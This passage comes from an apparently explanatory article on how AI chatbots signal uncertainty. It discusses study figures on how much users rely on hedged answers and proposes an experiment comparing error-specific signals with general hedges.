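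That calculation counts against scattering vague hedges across answers, but much less against signals based on real evidence of a problem. A signal that shows the likely kind of error can also keep the useful part of the answer usable. Someone planning a dinner conversation can use "roughly 310,000 to 350,000", while "I'm not sure, but" leaves them wondering whether the true figure is 50,000. It is still unknown whether people prefer these more specific signals, and a company may hesitate to add anything that makes its chatbot seem less capable than a competitor's.

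Users can also misread a signal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer that began with a given phrase.

| Phrase before the answer | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |

Few writers would expect a 16-point gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure". Typed signals avoid this problem because they don't grade confidence, but people can misunderstand them in other ways. Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed some researchers treating a publication year as a sign of authority, so "as of the 2016 census" might make a figure seem more official. "I found no source" might lead people to reject a true statement. In the experiment with Theta, 29 participants wrote that they had gone against an answer because it came without sources,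 and one called missing links a "red flag".

Telling users what to do next as well should reduce both risks. "Look for a newer estimate" shows that the census date is a limitation, and "don't cite it unless you find one" leaves open that the figure may be right. Designers would still have to test the exact wording, as Microsoft advises for hedges.

### A direct test

None of these trials compared typed signals, which name the likely kind of error, with general ones for the same errors. A direct test would show everyone the same answers with the same doubtful passages marked, and vary only the words beside them. One group would read "this may be wrong". A second would read "this may be wrong, so check it before you use it", and a third "this may be out of date, so look for a newer figure", or the equivalent for a rough or unsourced claim. A typed signal both names a problem and prompts an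 action, and the second group would help show which of these makes the difference.

Most of the answers in the trial should be right, as they are in everyday use. About one in five typed labels should name the wrong kind of error, so that the trial also measures whether wrong labels falsely reassure people. The researchers would record which check each person chose and whether they corrected the error. By a standard rule of thumb, detecting a ten-point difference in correct judgements, like the one between the cards and the support labels, takes about 350 independent judgements per group. Mei and colleagues had 90 for each display.
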